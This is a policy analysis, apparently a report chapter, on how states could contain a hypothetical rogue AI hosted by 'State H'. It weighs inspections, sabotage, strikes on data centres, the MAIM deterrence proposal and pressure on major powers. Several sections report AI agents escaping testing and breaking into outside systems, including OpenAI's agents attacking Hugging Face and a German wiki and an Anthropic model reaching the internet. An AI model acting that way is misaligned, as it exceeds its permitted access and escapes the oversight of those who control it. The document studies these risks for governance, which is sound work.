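No inspection can prove that H has kept no copy of the model, but the responding states can watch for signs that one is running. If the break-ins stop and do not resume after inspectors seal the servers, any remaining copy is either idle or doing something less harmful. H could strengthen this check by handing over the agents' logs and a copy of the model. Hospitals' security teams could study both to learn to recognise the model's methods. An idle copy would still be dangerous, since H could restart it within hours.

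The responding states should therefore pay in instalments, as long as they would worry about a hidden copy. They should also give H a few months to correct its declaration without penalty. Even Libya, the best example of voluntary disarmament, kept back some shells filled with mustard agent, which were discovered only after Gaddafi fell. And because a thief or a former engineer might run a copy without H's knowledge, a new attack should not end the payments automatically, but H should lose them if it refuses to help trace the source.

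George's advice to create a sense of urgency is risky here, because a public deadline would give H time to send copies of the agents abroad. The responding states could make the offer privately and have the network block ready before they mention force. If H's engineers have lost control of the agents, a threat would achieve nothing, and the most useful offer would be technicians who can help shut the agents down.

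## Sabotage and military strikes

If State H turned down every offer, the responding states could try to disable its data centre themselves. They could sabotage it in secret, through hackers, insiders or faulty parts, or attack it openly with missiles, aircraft or soldiers. Governments have done both to nuclear programmes, and in March 2026 Iran attacked commercial data centres with drones.

### What an attack has to accomplish

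Attackers first have to find the target. When the Gulf War began in 1991, American planners had two Iraqi nuclear sites on their target list. The list grew to eight during the war, and inspectors later found about twenty. The largest AI sites are much easier to find. Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* gives an estimate of 751 megawatts for one that Anthropic and Amazon run in Indiana, whereas State H's site draws about three megawatts.

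Attackers then have to reach the target. Iran built its Fordow enrichment plant inside a mountain, and the Arms Control Association's *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran's Nuclear Program* reports that the United States attacked the plant with its largest conventional bomb, which it had never used before. Saboteurs may find it equally hard to get into a network with no outside connection.

A weapon that gets past the defenses will probably do serious damage, because fire and the water used to put it out both ruin computers. But the attackers also have to stop the host state from replacing the chips and reloading the model from a copy, and they have to deal with any retaliation, which may target their allies or their trade.

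### Iraq and Syria

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad that had not yet started operating. Iraq was at war with Iran and did not retaliate. The UN Security Council, including the United States, condemned the attack, but many people came to believe it had stopped Saddam Hussein from getting nuclear weapons.

Historians are less sure that the attack on Iraq's Osiraq reactor succeeded. Reiter, in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the “Success” at Osiraq*, doubts that it did, partly because the reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium. Braut-Hegghammer, in *Revisiting Osirak*, drew on new Iraqi sources and found that the raid pushed Iraq onto a slower, more difficult technical route but also triggered a secret weapons programme where none had existed. Iraq ran that programme very inefficiently, but ten years later it was on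 the threshold of being able to build a bomb.

The raid delayed Saddam if he would have ordered a weapons programme anyway, but if he would have been content with a reactor under inspection, it helped to create the programme Israel feared.

The attack on Syria went better. On 6 September 2007 Israel destroyed a reactor that Syria was secretly building in its eastern desert with North Korean help. Israeli intelligence had photographs from inside the building. Israel did not admit the attack until 2018, and its silence let President Bashar al-Assad deny that the reactor had existed and avoid having to respond. Syria bulldozed the ruins and, as far as anyone knows, never rebuilt. Syria had only one reactor, needed foreign help to build another, and had not yet made any plutonium to hide. State H is past that stage, because its model is finished and easy to move.

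### Stuxnet

Stuxnet was malicious software that damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant by changing their speed while the operators' screens showed normal readings. Researchers discovered it in 2010, and most attribute it to the United States and Israel, which have never officially admitted responsibility.

Iran replaced about 1,000 of its roughly 9,000 centrifuges around the time of the Stuxnet attack. American officials told the New York Times that the sabotage had set Iran back by 18 months to two years. Ivanka Barzashka, a researcher at King's College London, disagreed in 2013. She pointed out that Iran's capacity to enrich uranium grew while Stuxnet was supposedly destroying it, and argued that the attack may have helped Iran by exposing weaknesses it could then fix. The dispute is hard to settle because Iran's centrifuges often broke down for other reasons.

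The main attraction of sabotage is that it can avoid starting a war, as Stuxnet did. But Stuxnet spread to about 100,000 computers, many of them outside Iran, and American officials suspected that later Iranian cyberattacks on American banks were retaliation. Sabotage of State H's servers would also be easier to undo, because H could restore damaged model weights from a backup the same day, whereas Iran had to build new centrifuges.

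### Iran in 2025 and 2026

The twelve-day bombing campaign of June 2025 destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be operating in Iran, according to Murphy's *Explainer-The status of Iran's uranium enrichment programme* (2026). The Institute for Science and International Security's *Post-Attack Assessment of the First 12 Days of Israeli Strikes* concluded that the attacks had "effectively destroyed" Iran's centrifuge programme, which would take a long time to recover. The Miami Herald reports that before the campaign, American intelligence agencies thought Iran could probably build a bomb in three to six months if it tried.

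Iran had already enriched about ten bombs' worth of uranium close to weapons grade, and not all of it was accounted for after the bombing. Ynet's *Trump claims nuclear deal exit stopped Iran bomb, but facts say otherwise* reported in June 2026 that American satellites had not located all of it. Some may be under rubble and some hidden. Iran also has places where it could restart the programme, and the Institute for Science and International Security's *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites* (2025) names the tunnels at Pickaxe Mountain as one candidate. The attackers also lost track of much of the programme, because Iran has kept inspectors out of the bombed sites since the strikes.

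On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran again. President Donald Trump had said in June 2025 that Iran's nuclear programme was "obliterated", but his aides justified the new war by saying Iran had been weeks from a bomb, according to PBS News' *As U.S. goals shift after 6 months of Iran war*.

Experts disagree about what the second round of attacks achieved. Those quoted in PolitiFact's *Enriched uranium stockpile undercuts Trump claim of Iran's essential denuclearization* thought it had not weakened Iran's nuclear capabilities any further. Vilches Arguello (2026) reports in *US, Israel Cripple Iran’s Nuclear Weaponization Work, New Report Shows* that the Institute for Science and International Security found a major setback to Iran's ability to develop weapons, because the strikes had wrecked facilities and killed important staff. Both may be partly right, since killing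 weapons designers makes it harder to turn uranium into a bomb but leaves the uranium for their replacements to use.

Iran responded mainly by choking off traffic through the Strait of Hormuz, which carries about a fifth of the world's oil. The two sides agreed on a truce in April and, in June, on a memorandum that provided for reopening the strait and allowed 60 days to reach a nuclear deal. Davenport (2026) writes in *Trump Threatens Economic Warfare on Iran* that the 60 days ran out in August without a deal. In October the United States was still asking Iran for a "meaningful" cut in its capacity to enrich uranium.

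Attacks on nuclear facilities are too few for reliable statistics. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* surveys the cases in which governments bombed such facilities or considered doing so, and describes attacks as relatively rare. The Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* concludes that strikes may halt a programme temporarily, but can also drive it underground and leave the attacker with a false sense of security. It describes strikes as more dangerous when the target already has advanced capabilities. Syria and Iran fit that pattern, since Syria lost an unfinished reactor and Iran kept material it had spent years making.

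### Iran's attack on Amazon's data centres

On 1 March 2026, a day after the war began, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and damaged a third in Bahrain. The Uptime Institute, which studies data-centre reliability, called the strikes the first confirmed military attack on a very large cloud company, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*. Iranian state television said the sites supported the enemy's military and intelligence work.

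Amazon divides each of its regions into zones with separate buildings and power, so that customers can keep operating if one zone fails. The drones put two of the three Emirati zones out of action. They damaged buildings and cut power, and in places the water used to fight fires caused further damage. *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the outages affected banking and payments. But Fortune's *Iran's revenge drones damage data centers for Amazon Web Services* (2026) notes that the disruption stayed fairly local, unlike some of Amazon's past software failures, which spread around the world.

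In September Amazon told customers that it could not restore data stored only in Bahrain or only in one of the Emirati zones. The damage in Bahrain had reached several zones at once, which was more than the system was designed to withstand, according to InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026). Most customers were already running again in other regions, however, after restoring backups or copying whatever data they could still reach, according to Haranas's *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (2026).

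A few drones can therefore close a data centre for at least six months, even in a country with modern air defences. They can also permanently destroy any data that isn't backed up elsewhere. A government sheltering a dangerous AI would have good reason to keep backups. It might also move its servers underground. Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* reports that the Emirates are considering building underground.

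### When a data centre is a lawful target

A state that attacks a data centre needs a legal ground for using force, usually self-defence. It must also show that the building is a lawful target under the law of armed conflict, which presumes that buildings are civilian. A data centre loses its civilian protection if it makes an effective contribution to military action and attacking it offers a definite advantage.

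Lawyers interviewed by The Intercept said that whether a data centre is a military target depends on what it is doing at the time of the attack. A centre used only or mainly by armed forces counts as one. When a centre serves both soldiers and civilians, as many do, the dominant legal view is that the whole building can become a military target. The attacker must still weigh the harm to civilians against the military gain. Klaudia Klonowska and Michael Schmitt add that an attacker must limit the strike to the area with the military servers if it can. That is difficult when even the cloud company may not know what its customers are running.

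State H's site would qualify as a military objective if H's armed forces were using the agents to fight the responding states. It is much less clear that agents stealing research or extorting ransoms contribute to "military action". The United States, unlike most countries, also accepts attacks on economic activity that sustains a war. If H's own hospitals relied on the same servers, harm to their patients would count as civilian harm when weighing a strike.

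The law also calls for a warning before an attack that may hurt civilians, unless circumstances do not permit one. A warning to H would give its engineers time to copy the model, so the attackers would probably rely on that exception. They could reduce the danger to staff by attacking at night.

### What an attack leaves behind

Suppose the host keeps the weights at five sites, and the attackers have a 0.9 chance of finding and destroying each one. If the chances are independent, the chance of destroying all five is

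$$0.9^5\approx0.59.$$

So there is a 41 percent chance that at least one copy survives, and one is enough to restore the model. To be 90 percent sure of destroying all five copies, the attackers would need about a 98 percent chance of success at each site.

The chances of success at the five sites may not be independent. An engineer who defected with a list of sites could make success at all five much more likely. But if there is a sixth copy the attackers don't know about, they have no chance of destroying every copy, however accurate their bombs are.

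Chips, unlike weights, cannot be restored from a backup. If H spread its 2,000 chips evenly over the five sites, the same attack would destroy 1,800 of them on average. Destroying chips is therefore enough, even if the weights survive, when the danger depends on scale and the host cannot replace the chips quickly. An attack on a site that is training a new model can meet both conditions, because training needs thousands of chips working together for months.

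An attack on a finished model may still gain some time. If H could smuggle in 200 chips a month, it would take nine months to replace the 1,800. Hospitals could use those months to repair their systems. But if a few servers are enough to do the worst damage, or if the agents can rent computing abroad, losing the chips makes little difference.

Bombing would also destroy the logs that might show whether a copy had left the site. Soldiers raiding the site could retrieve the logs. In September 2024, about 120 Israeli commandos landed at an underground missile factory in western Syria, took documents and blew up the machinery. A raid on H would endanger the attackers' soldiers, and its success would depend on H's forces reacting as slowly as Syria's did.

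### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The best-known proposal for sabotaging AI projects is aimed at great powers. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) considers a state that races to build superintelligence to dominate the others. Its rivals have good reason to stop the project, because every country is in danger if the state loses control of the AI, and they are at the state's mercy if it keeps control. Large data centres are also fairly easy to sabotage. A state that sees this should expect its project to fail and may never start it.

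The three call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. They think it already exists and that governments should deliberately maintain it, partly by agreeing on a ladder of increasingly severe responses. The last column of the table applies their ladder to a finished model like State H's.

| Step | Examples | Effect on a finished model |
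|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Spying on developers' messages, devices and buildings | Might reveal where the copies are |
| Covert sabotage | Spoiling a training run, making chips fail more often | Slows the agents, but there may be no training run to spoil |
| Open cyberattack | Disabling a data centre or its power plant, deleting code | Stops the agents until the host makes repairs |
| Physical attack | Bombing a data centre or its power plant | Destroys chips, but not copies elsewhere |
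| Wider hostilities | Attacking many data centres, threatening other assets | Depends on what else the host values |

Hendrycks and colleagues expect that physical attacks will probably be unnecessary, because cyberattacks can do the job.

One objection is that a state could hide or bury its project. Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist, argued in 2025 that outsiders may misjudge how far a rival has got, since chips and buildings are imperfect signs of progress. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that building underground takes three to five times as long and would raise the cost of the largest projects to several hundred billion dollars. Spies and hackers could still get in, and rivals could threaten something other than the data centre. This is a good answer for a site that draws hundreds of megawatts, but it does not work for State H, which could fit its servers into an existing tunnel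 or a ministry basement.

The proposal is also vague about what would trigger an attack. Under it, a state can expect sabotage if any rival believes its project poses an unacceptable risk, but two governments may judge the same project very differently. AI improves gradually, so there is no obvious moment to act. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest inspections to separate dangerous projects from ordinary AI services. They also suggest, in an idea they call speculative, that AI systems might carry out the inspections and report only whether a site was breaking the rules. Inspections would make mistakes less likely, but governments would still have to agree on which projects are too dangerous.

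The hardest problem is escalation. MAIM requires a state to attack first, in peacetime, while its rival can still hit back, whereas under nuclear deterrence each side holds its fire unless the other attacks. Hendrycks and colleagues propose limiting the danger by building data centres far from cities and favouring cyberattacks that leave few traces. But sabotage cannot deter anyone if nobody notices it, and a victim that does notice has to guess what else the attackers have broken into. A conflict can also spread far beyond its original targets. In the war with Iran, Iran replied to attacks on its territory by hitting Amazon and closing a shipping lane.

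MAIM fits State H poorly for two other reasons. Hendrycks and colleagues say it works only between rational governments, and they rely on chip controls to deal with terrorists and small pariah states. MAIM is also meant to stop projects before they succeed, but H's agents are already running.

### Yudkowsky's call for air strikes

In March 2023, Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, called in Time magazine for a worldwide halt to large training runs. He wrote that governments should be willing to "destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", even in a country that had not agreed to the halt, and he thought this worth some risk of nuclear war. Article XII of the institute's later draft treaty would make part of this idea an agreed procedure for members.

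Yudkowsky's conclusion follows from how likely he thinks extinction is. Someone who expects a superintelligence to kill everyone will accept almost any war that prevents it, because even a nuclear war would leave survivors. Someone who puts the chance at 1 percent, or who thinks an air strike would only delay the project by a year, could reasonably refuse to risk war. He was also writing about large training clusters, where destroying the chips can stop the work.

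Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) that such force may not be needed. If racing to superintelligence endangers the winner as well as the loser, each government is better off holding back as long as it can check that the others are doing the same, so governments would need verification more than military force. The argument is persuasive for two great powers that both believe in the danger, but like Martin and Kelly's case for a US-Chinese bargain, it gives a small host such as H little reason to stop.

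### Attacking State H

Suppose State H has no nuclear weapons. The responding states could destroy its data centre, but on the known facts they would have no legal right to, and they don't know whether the model exists anywhere else. Before attacking, they should have evidence that the agents are killing people or about to do so, and that the agents need all 2,000 chips to do this harm. They would also need to keep replacement chips out of State H long enough to make the attack worthwhile.

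If those conditions were met, they should first cut the site's network links, so that nobody could send the weights abroad during the attack, and then hit every known site at once. Sabotage would be better if it could stop the agents for a few weeks, because hospitals could change their passwords in that time and H might not feel obliged to respond. A raid would make more sense if the main worry were hidden copies.

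Even without missiles, H could retaliate by publishing the model's weights. Anyone with a suitable server could then run the model, so the responding states would face an unknown number of dangerous sites instead of one. H might threaten this in advance, or leave a copy with someone abroad who had orders to release it. The threat is less serious if the model was already free to download, but then destroying H's copy also achieves less.

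Even a host without nuclear weapons may be too dangerous to attack. In 1994 William Perry, the American defence secretary, had a plan to destroy North Korea's reactor at Yongbyon and was confident it would work. He did not recommend it, because North Korea might have responded by invading the South, which could have killed tens of thousands of soldiers.

Other states could attack H even though it has nuclear weapons. India struck air bases in Pakistan in May 2025, although both countries have nuclear weapons, and the fighting stopped after four days. But the risk would be out of proportion to anything H's agents have done so far. If there were a 1 percent chance that H would respond with a nuclear weapon that killed 200,000 people, the expected death toll would be 2,000, whereas the agents are not known to have killed anyone.

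Even sabotage could provoke a nuclear attack. If malicious software spread from the data centre into H's military networks, as Stuxnet spread beyond Natanz, H's generals might think that someone was trying to disable their nuclear weapons before an invasion. They would have to decide quickly whether to use those weapons or risk losing them. Against a nuclear-armed H, the responding states should therefore leave the site's computers alone unless they are sure that the computers have no connection to the nuclear forces, which outsiders can rarely be.

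## When the host is a major power

The responding states could do little against a major power that sheltered a dangerous AI, and nuclear weapons are only one reason. The most likely major-power hosts are the United States and China, whose companies make nearly all of the most capable models. Either government might shelter such a system without hostile intent, because it believed a company's assurances that the system was safe or feared that a shutdown would give its rival the lead.

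### What a major power can block

Most of the measures that might work on State H depend on it being unable to stop a UN vote or do without foreign chips and money. Those conditions largely don't hold for the United States and China.

| Strength | What it weakens | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security Council veto | Binding UN orders | Has one | Has one |
| Nuclear weapons | Strikes and threats of force | Thousands of warheads | Hundreds of warheads |
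| Its own chips | Export controls | Designs most of the best chips, but needs Taiwanese factories and Dutch machines | Makes its own, but fewer and less efficient ones |
| Control of others' supplies | Economic sanctions | Dollar payments, cloud computing, leading AI models | Rare earths and other minerals |

A major power that controls important supplies can retaliate by restricting them, as China did in 2025. China refines about 90 percent of the world's rare earths, metals used in magnets for cars and weapons. In April it responded to American tariffs by requiring licences to export seven of them, and within weeks some foreign carmakers had to pause production. It announced much wider controls in October. By the end of that month each country had suspended its latest measures for a year, including an American rule that would have extended export controls to subsidiaries of blacklisted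 Chinese companies.

Even severe sanctions can fail to change the policy of a country with a large economy. Western governments froze about $300 billion of Russia's reserves after it invaded Ukraine in 2022, and Russia kept fighting. China would be harder to sanction because its economy is roughly eight times the size of Russia's. The United States would be harder still, since the most effective financial penalty is exclusion from American banks.

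### Europe's inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

The European Union is inquiring into OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face and a similar episode at Anthropic, whose model reached the internet during testing and got into the systems of three organisations. The United States is not sheltering these systems in the sense used here, because the companies disclosed the incidents themselves. But the inquiries test how much a foreign regulator can learn about American AI laboratories, using powers that Europe would need if an American company or its government stopped cooperating.

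OpenAI and Anthropic first gave documents to the AI Office, which supervises advanced models for the European Commission. The office found these insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal investigations could open that month or in January. The Commission says only that it is assessing the companies' replies, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

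The EU's AI Act binds foreign companies that put general-purpose models on the European market. The Commission has been able to enforce those rules since 2 August 2026. Its notice *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists loss of control among the risks that developers of the most advanced models must address. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes the AI Office's three main powers: it can demand documents, evaluate a model directly (with access to its source code if necessary) and ask the company to correct a problem. Fines can reach 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and the Commission can also fine a company for refusing information or access.

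The companies may be able to rely on the Act's exemption for research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, though the text that Mishcon de Reya reproduces excludes "testing in real world conditions". OpenAI meant to test its agents in isolation, but they reached real systems. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) notes that the model with the broadest confirmed role in the attack was a research model for internal use only.

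The Commission told MLex (2026) that internal use might count as placing a model on the market, and that it would decide case by case. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, replied that this did not give enough legal certainty. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risks, argued that the exemption cannot cover an agent that has left its test environment and is operating in the real world. Uuk has the better policy argument, since the exemption makes sense only while a test stays contained. But a court could conclude that an accidental escape is not a "test", and then the duties would depend on whether the company had placed that model on the market.

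The AI Office also has few people for the job and depends on others to notice incidents. Agence Europe reported earlier in 2026 that 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. When OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki, outside researchers discovered it before the company or the regulator did, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

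### What Europe could do if refused

An earlier case suggests that the United States would threaten trade retaliation over a large fine. On 23 July 2026 the EU fined Google €890 million under its digital competition rules. The next day President Donald Trump announced a trade investigation of the EU, said its penalties on American technology companies would be "entirely reversed" and predicted a substantial tariff (Superville and Binkley, 2026, *Trump says the US will investigate EU trade practices*). That dispute began before the AI inquiries and did not concern them.

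Europe may face tariffs whatever it does about AI. In November the United States proposed new tariffs on 14 economies, including China and the EU, over excess manufacturing capacity (Stan, 2026, *US proposes new tariffs on 14 partners, including China and the EU*). A tariff threat has less effect on a government that expects the tariff anyway.

If OpenAI refused to answer and the American government supported it, the Commission could ask the company under Article 93 to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. That goes further than fines, which one lawyer told MLex are the most the AI Office can impose. After a recall, OpenAI would lose its European sales and many European companies would lose a tool they use. But a recall would not shut down a research model that runs in an American data centre and was never sold in Europe. It would have even less effect on a Chinese model such as DeepSeek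 V4 Pro, because anyone in Europe who has already downloaded the weights can keep running them.

Europe could retaliate more broadly. An EU law in force since December 2023 allows tariffs and limits on services and public contracts when a foreign government uses trade to force a change in European policy. The Netherlands could also restrict sales of ASML's chip-making machines, though factories that already have them would keep producing for some time. *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, from Stanford's Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance, warns that a country may be able to use this kind of leverage only once, because suppliers and customers then look for alternatives. Europe would do better to save it for a case in which a system is still attacking people than to use it in a dispute about paperwork.

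### The order that cut off Anthropic's models

Europe also has to consider what the United States could withhold. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend foreigners' access to its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees and in effect disabled the models for every customer (Csernatoni and Pawlak, *When AI Agents Attack*, 2026). Access returned on 1 July.

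Users abroad lost access to the models for nearly three weeks because of a decision their governments took no part in. The Stanford programme found that people abroad reacted mainly with alarm at an American "kill switch" and paid less attention to the models' dangerous abilities. This will make it harder for the United States to organise a campaign against another host, because governments that fear dependence on American AI may suspect that a safety demand is meant to keep them dependent.

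The order also shows that the American government can act within days when it wants to. If it sheltered a dangerous system run by an American company, it could not easily claim that it lacked the power to intervene. But the order concerned foreigners' access to the models. It did not require Anthropic to stop running them, so a system that was dangerous inside the laboratory would have stayed dangerous.

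Csernatoni and Pawlak want Europe to reduce its dependence on American models and build its own AI defences. That would take years, but it would make a European threat to recall an American model more believable, because Europe would lose less by carrying it out.

### China's chips and its talks with the United States

China has much less computing power than the United States. In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that one of China's largest AI data centres, Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, had about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and even its best chips use more energy than Nvidia's for the same work.

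The gap matters most for training. Epoch AI's smuggling figures imply that China had around two million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, a thousand times as many as State H. China could run a dangerous model for years even if every foreign supplier stopped selling to it. Its own chips are also becoming good enough to run such a model. In December 2026, TechNode reported that, according to DeepSeek, Huawei's Ascend 950 chips already handle substantial live traffic for DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash model.

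So outsiders could slow China's next model more easily than they could stop its current one.

Talks between the United States and China have produced little that would help in a crisis. The two governments held their first official meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, but their statement included no means of verification. At the end of 2026, neither government had a right to inspect the other's AI laboratories or data centres.

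### The Krasnoyarsk radar

The Soviet Union had a UN Security Council veto, nuclear weapons and its own suppliers, but other governments still got it to give up an illegal radar. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 strictly limited American and Soviet defences against nuclear missiles. It allowed new early-warning radars only along the edge of each country's own territory, facing outward, because a large radar deep inland could help direct a nationwide missile defence.

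In 1983 American satellites spotted a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. It was about 750 kilometres from the nearest border and faced north-east across thousands of kilometres of Soviet land. The Soviet government said the radar was for tracking satellites, which the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed, but it looked almost identical to a known early-warning radar at Pechora. The military had chosen the site largely because building in the permafrost further north would have cost more.

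The United States repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of a violation. In 1985 Moscow offered to stop building the radar if the Americans gave up modernising their own radars in Greenland and Britain, which Moscow also called violations. Washington refused. In September 1987 Moscow let three members of the US Congress visit the unfinished site, and the next month it halted construction. In 1988 the Reagan administration said it could not conclude an agreement cutting long-range nuclear weapons while the radar stood.

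The Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, wanted the agreement on long-range weapons. In September 1989 his foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, promised to dismantle the radar without conditions, and a month later he told the Soviet parliament that the radar had broken the treaty. The two countries signed the agreement in July 1991.

### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Soviet Union also signed the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which bans the development and stockpiling of these weapons but does not provide for inspections. Within a few years the Soviet government had secretly expanded its weapons work into the largest such programme in history, with tens of thousands of employees. Much of the work took place inside Biopreparat, an organisation that claimed to make vaccines and medicines.

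In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected the truth but could not prove it, and the Soviet biological weapons programme continued for another decade.

Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in October 1989 and described what Biopreparat was doing. The British and American governments confronted Gorbachev in private, partly because a public scandal might have weakened him and endangered their other negotiations. In January 1991 their experts visited four Biopreparat sites. Their hosts denied everything and kept them out of some rooms, but the visitors saw equipment that made little sense for vaccine work, including a chamber built for explosive tests.

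Boris Yeltsin, Russia's first president, admitted in 1992 that the Soviet biological weapons programme had existed and banned it. That September, Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to exchange visits, starting with non-military sites. Western teams saw several Russian sites in 1993 and 1994, and Russian teams visited American and British ones, including Pfizer plants. Then the talks stalled over access to military laboratories. Russia never opened its main ones, and the United States has concluded in recent compliance reports that Russia still has an offensive programme.

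### Why the radar came down

The radar was much easier to see. Whether it broke the treaty depended on its purpose, but satellite photographs showed that its design and the direction it faced suited early warning much better than satellite tracking. A fermenter's purpose is harder to determine, because it can grow bacteria for a vaccine or a weapon.

As with Syria's chemical weapons, a state is more tempted to cheat when the weapon is valuable and discovery is unlikely. The radar was almost certain to be discovered, and it was worth little because it was unfinished and badly placed. The laboratories were at little risk of discovery until someone defected, and the military valued them highly.

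The United States made the radar an obstacle to an agreement that Gorbachev wanted, which gave him a reason to overrule his generals. But in the biological weapons case, Britain and the United States held back because they feared losing agreements that they wanted themselves. Linking a dispute to a larger agreement helps only if the responding states are willing to go without that agreement.

It was also obvious when the Soviet Union had complied over the radar, because satellites could photograph the building's demolition. But Russia could destroy a fermenter in front of inspectors and still keep a few vials of bacteria in a freezer at a military base.

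Two cases are too few to distinguish between these explanations, and both happened as the Soviet Union was weakening. But they suggest where pressure on a major power could succeed. A giant training site is like the radar because outsiders can find it and see whether its cooling systems are working. A finished model on a few servers is more like the vials because it is harder to find.

### What other states can still do

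Foreign governments can put pressure on AI companies by restricting access to their markets, even when the companies' own government refuses to act. The EU could join Japan, South Korea and other large customers in making outside evaluation a condition of selling AI services to any of them. American and Chinese companies would face the same rule. A company that earned much of its revenue abroad might accept inspections that its government would have rejected. The rule would not affect a secret military system with no customers.

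Mutual inspection has worked between rivals. Under the 1987 treaty that banned American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles, Soviet inspectors lived beside a missile plant in Utah for 13 years, and American inspectors lived beside one in Votkinsk. They could check anything leaving the plant that was large enough to hold a banned missile. The United States and China could station inspectors at each other's largest AI sites to check that nobody was training a forbidden model. But inspectors at the gate could not detect a copied file, and each country would worry that its own model weights might be stolen. The two countries should begin by checking power use and counting chips, which would reveal less than giving inspectors access to the computers.

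An AI bargain could also be part of a wider one. China wants fewer restrictions on chips, and the United States wants reliable supplies of rare earths. But a government could then learn to keep a dangerous project as something to trade. The US approach to the radar is a sensible model. The United States refused to give up its own radars in exchange for the radar's removal, but it did make progress on other issues depend on that removal.

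Crisis lines cost little and would help even if the two states agreed on nothing else. Washington and Moscow set one up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. A line is useful only if both sides answer it, and in February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary. For AI, a permanent link between technical teams would be better than one between ministers. The teams could compare stolen credentials, as OpenAI and Hugging Face did, before either government decided that the other had ordered an attack.

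Each power could also reassure the other about its own AI. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers how the United States could show that it would not use a large lead in AI to threaten other countries' survival. Rivals that believed this would have less reason to launch the preemptive attacks that MAIM predicts. China would face the same problem of convincing its rivals if it took the lead.

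A promise not to attack is hard to believe in this situation because AI might make a country so powerful that the consequences of breaking its word no longer mattered, and because a later government might have different aims. Patell and Guest therefore consider ways to make an attack difficult or impossible, as well as promises that would harm a country if it broke them. They think restraint is more feasible if rivals are unsure how decisive AI will be, because partial reassurance may then be enough to prevent a war.

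Restraint is most useful when a rival can see it. Patell and Guest discuss writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules that govern a model's behaviour, but a rival could not tell which rules a hidden copy followed. A limit on the size of training sites would be easier to check, and it would also slow the development of new systems that the host itself might be unable to control.

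### If State H were the United States or China

Suppose State H's 2,000 chips were in Nevada or Gansu, and the host government denied that its agents were attacking foreign hospitals. The site would be one small data centre among many, and closing it would hardly reduce the country's computing power. The responding states could not bomb it without risking nuclear war, and sanctions large enough to matter would damage their own economies.

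Other states should first privately send the host's technical staff the addresses and credentials the agents used, and ask the staff to stop the attacks. A major power is more likely than most hosts to have an owner nearby who can stop them, as OpenAI could. If the host government refuses, the other states could publish the evidence, close their markets to the company that made the model, and delay an agreement the host wants. They should also offer the host visits to a comparable site of their own, so that accepting inspectors would not look like surrender.

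## Limiting the harm when the AI keeps running

State H may refuse every offer or take years to give way. Its agents would keep breaking into hospitals in the meantime. The responding states would have to make those break-ins harder and less damaging, which they can mostly do at home without H's consent.

### Defending the targets

The agents could get around any single defence, so the responding states would need several.

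| Measure | What it stops | What gets past it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patching and hardening | Break-ins through known software flaws | Unknown flaws, stolen passwords | Staff time, equipment out of service |
| Filtering traffic from H | Direct connections from H | Traffic relayed through hacked computers elsewhere | H's residents lose contact with the outside |
| Identity checks on people who rent computing or move money | Agents using false names | Stolen accounts, companies that skip the checks | Paperwork and less privacy for honest customers |
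| Tracing and freezing funds | Payments for servers and passwords | Money that moves faster than investigators | Some innocent people lose access to their money |
| Shared incident reports | The same method working on one victim after another | The first attack of each kind | Embarrassment and lawsuits for those who report |
| Fallback systems | Deaths and chaos while computers are down | Theft of data | Duplicate equipment and regular drills |

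Patching can prevent a lot of harm. The WannaCry malware that disrupted British hospitals in 2017 used a flaw that Microsoft had patched two months earlier, but many hospitals had not installed the patch. Hospitals are often slow to install patches because they cannot easily take equipment out of use, and some scanners run on software that nobody updates any more.

But agents can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$ and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of $n$ attempts succeeds is

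$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

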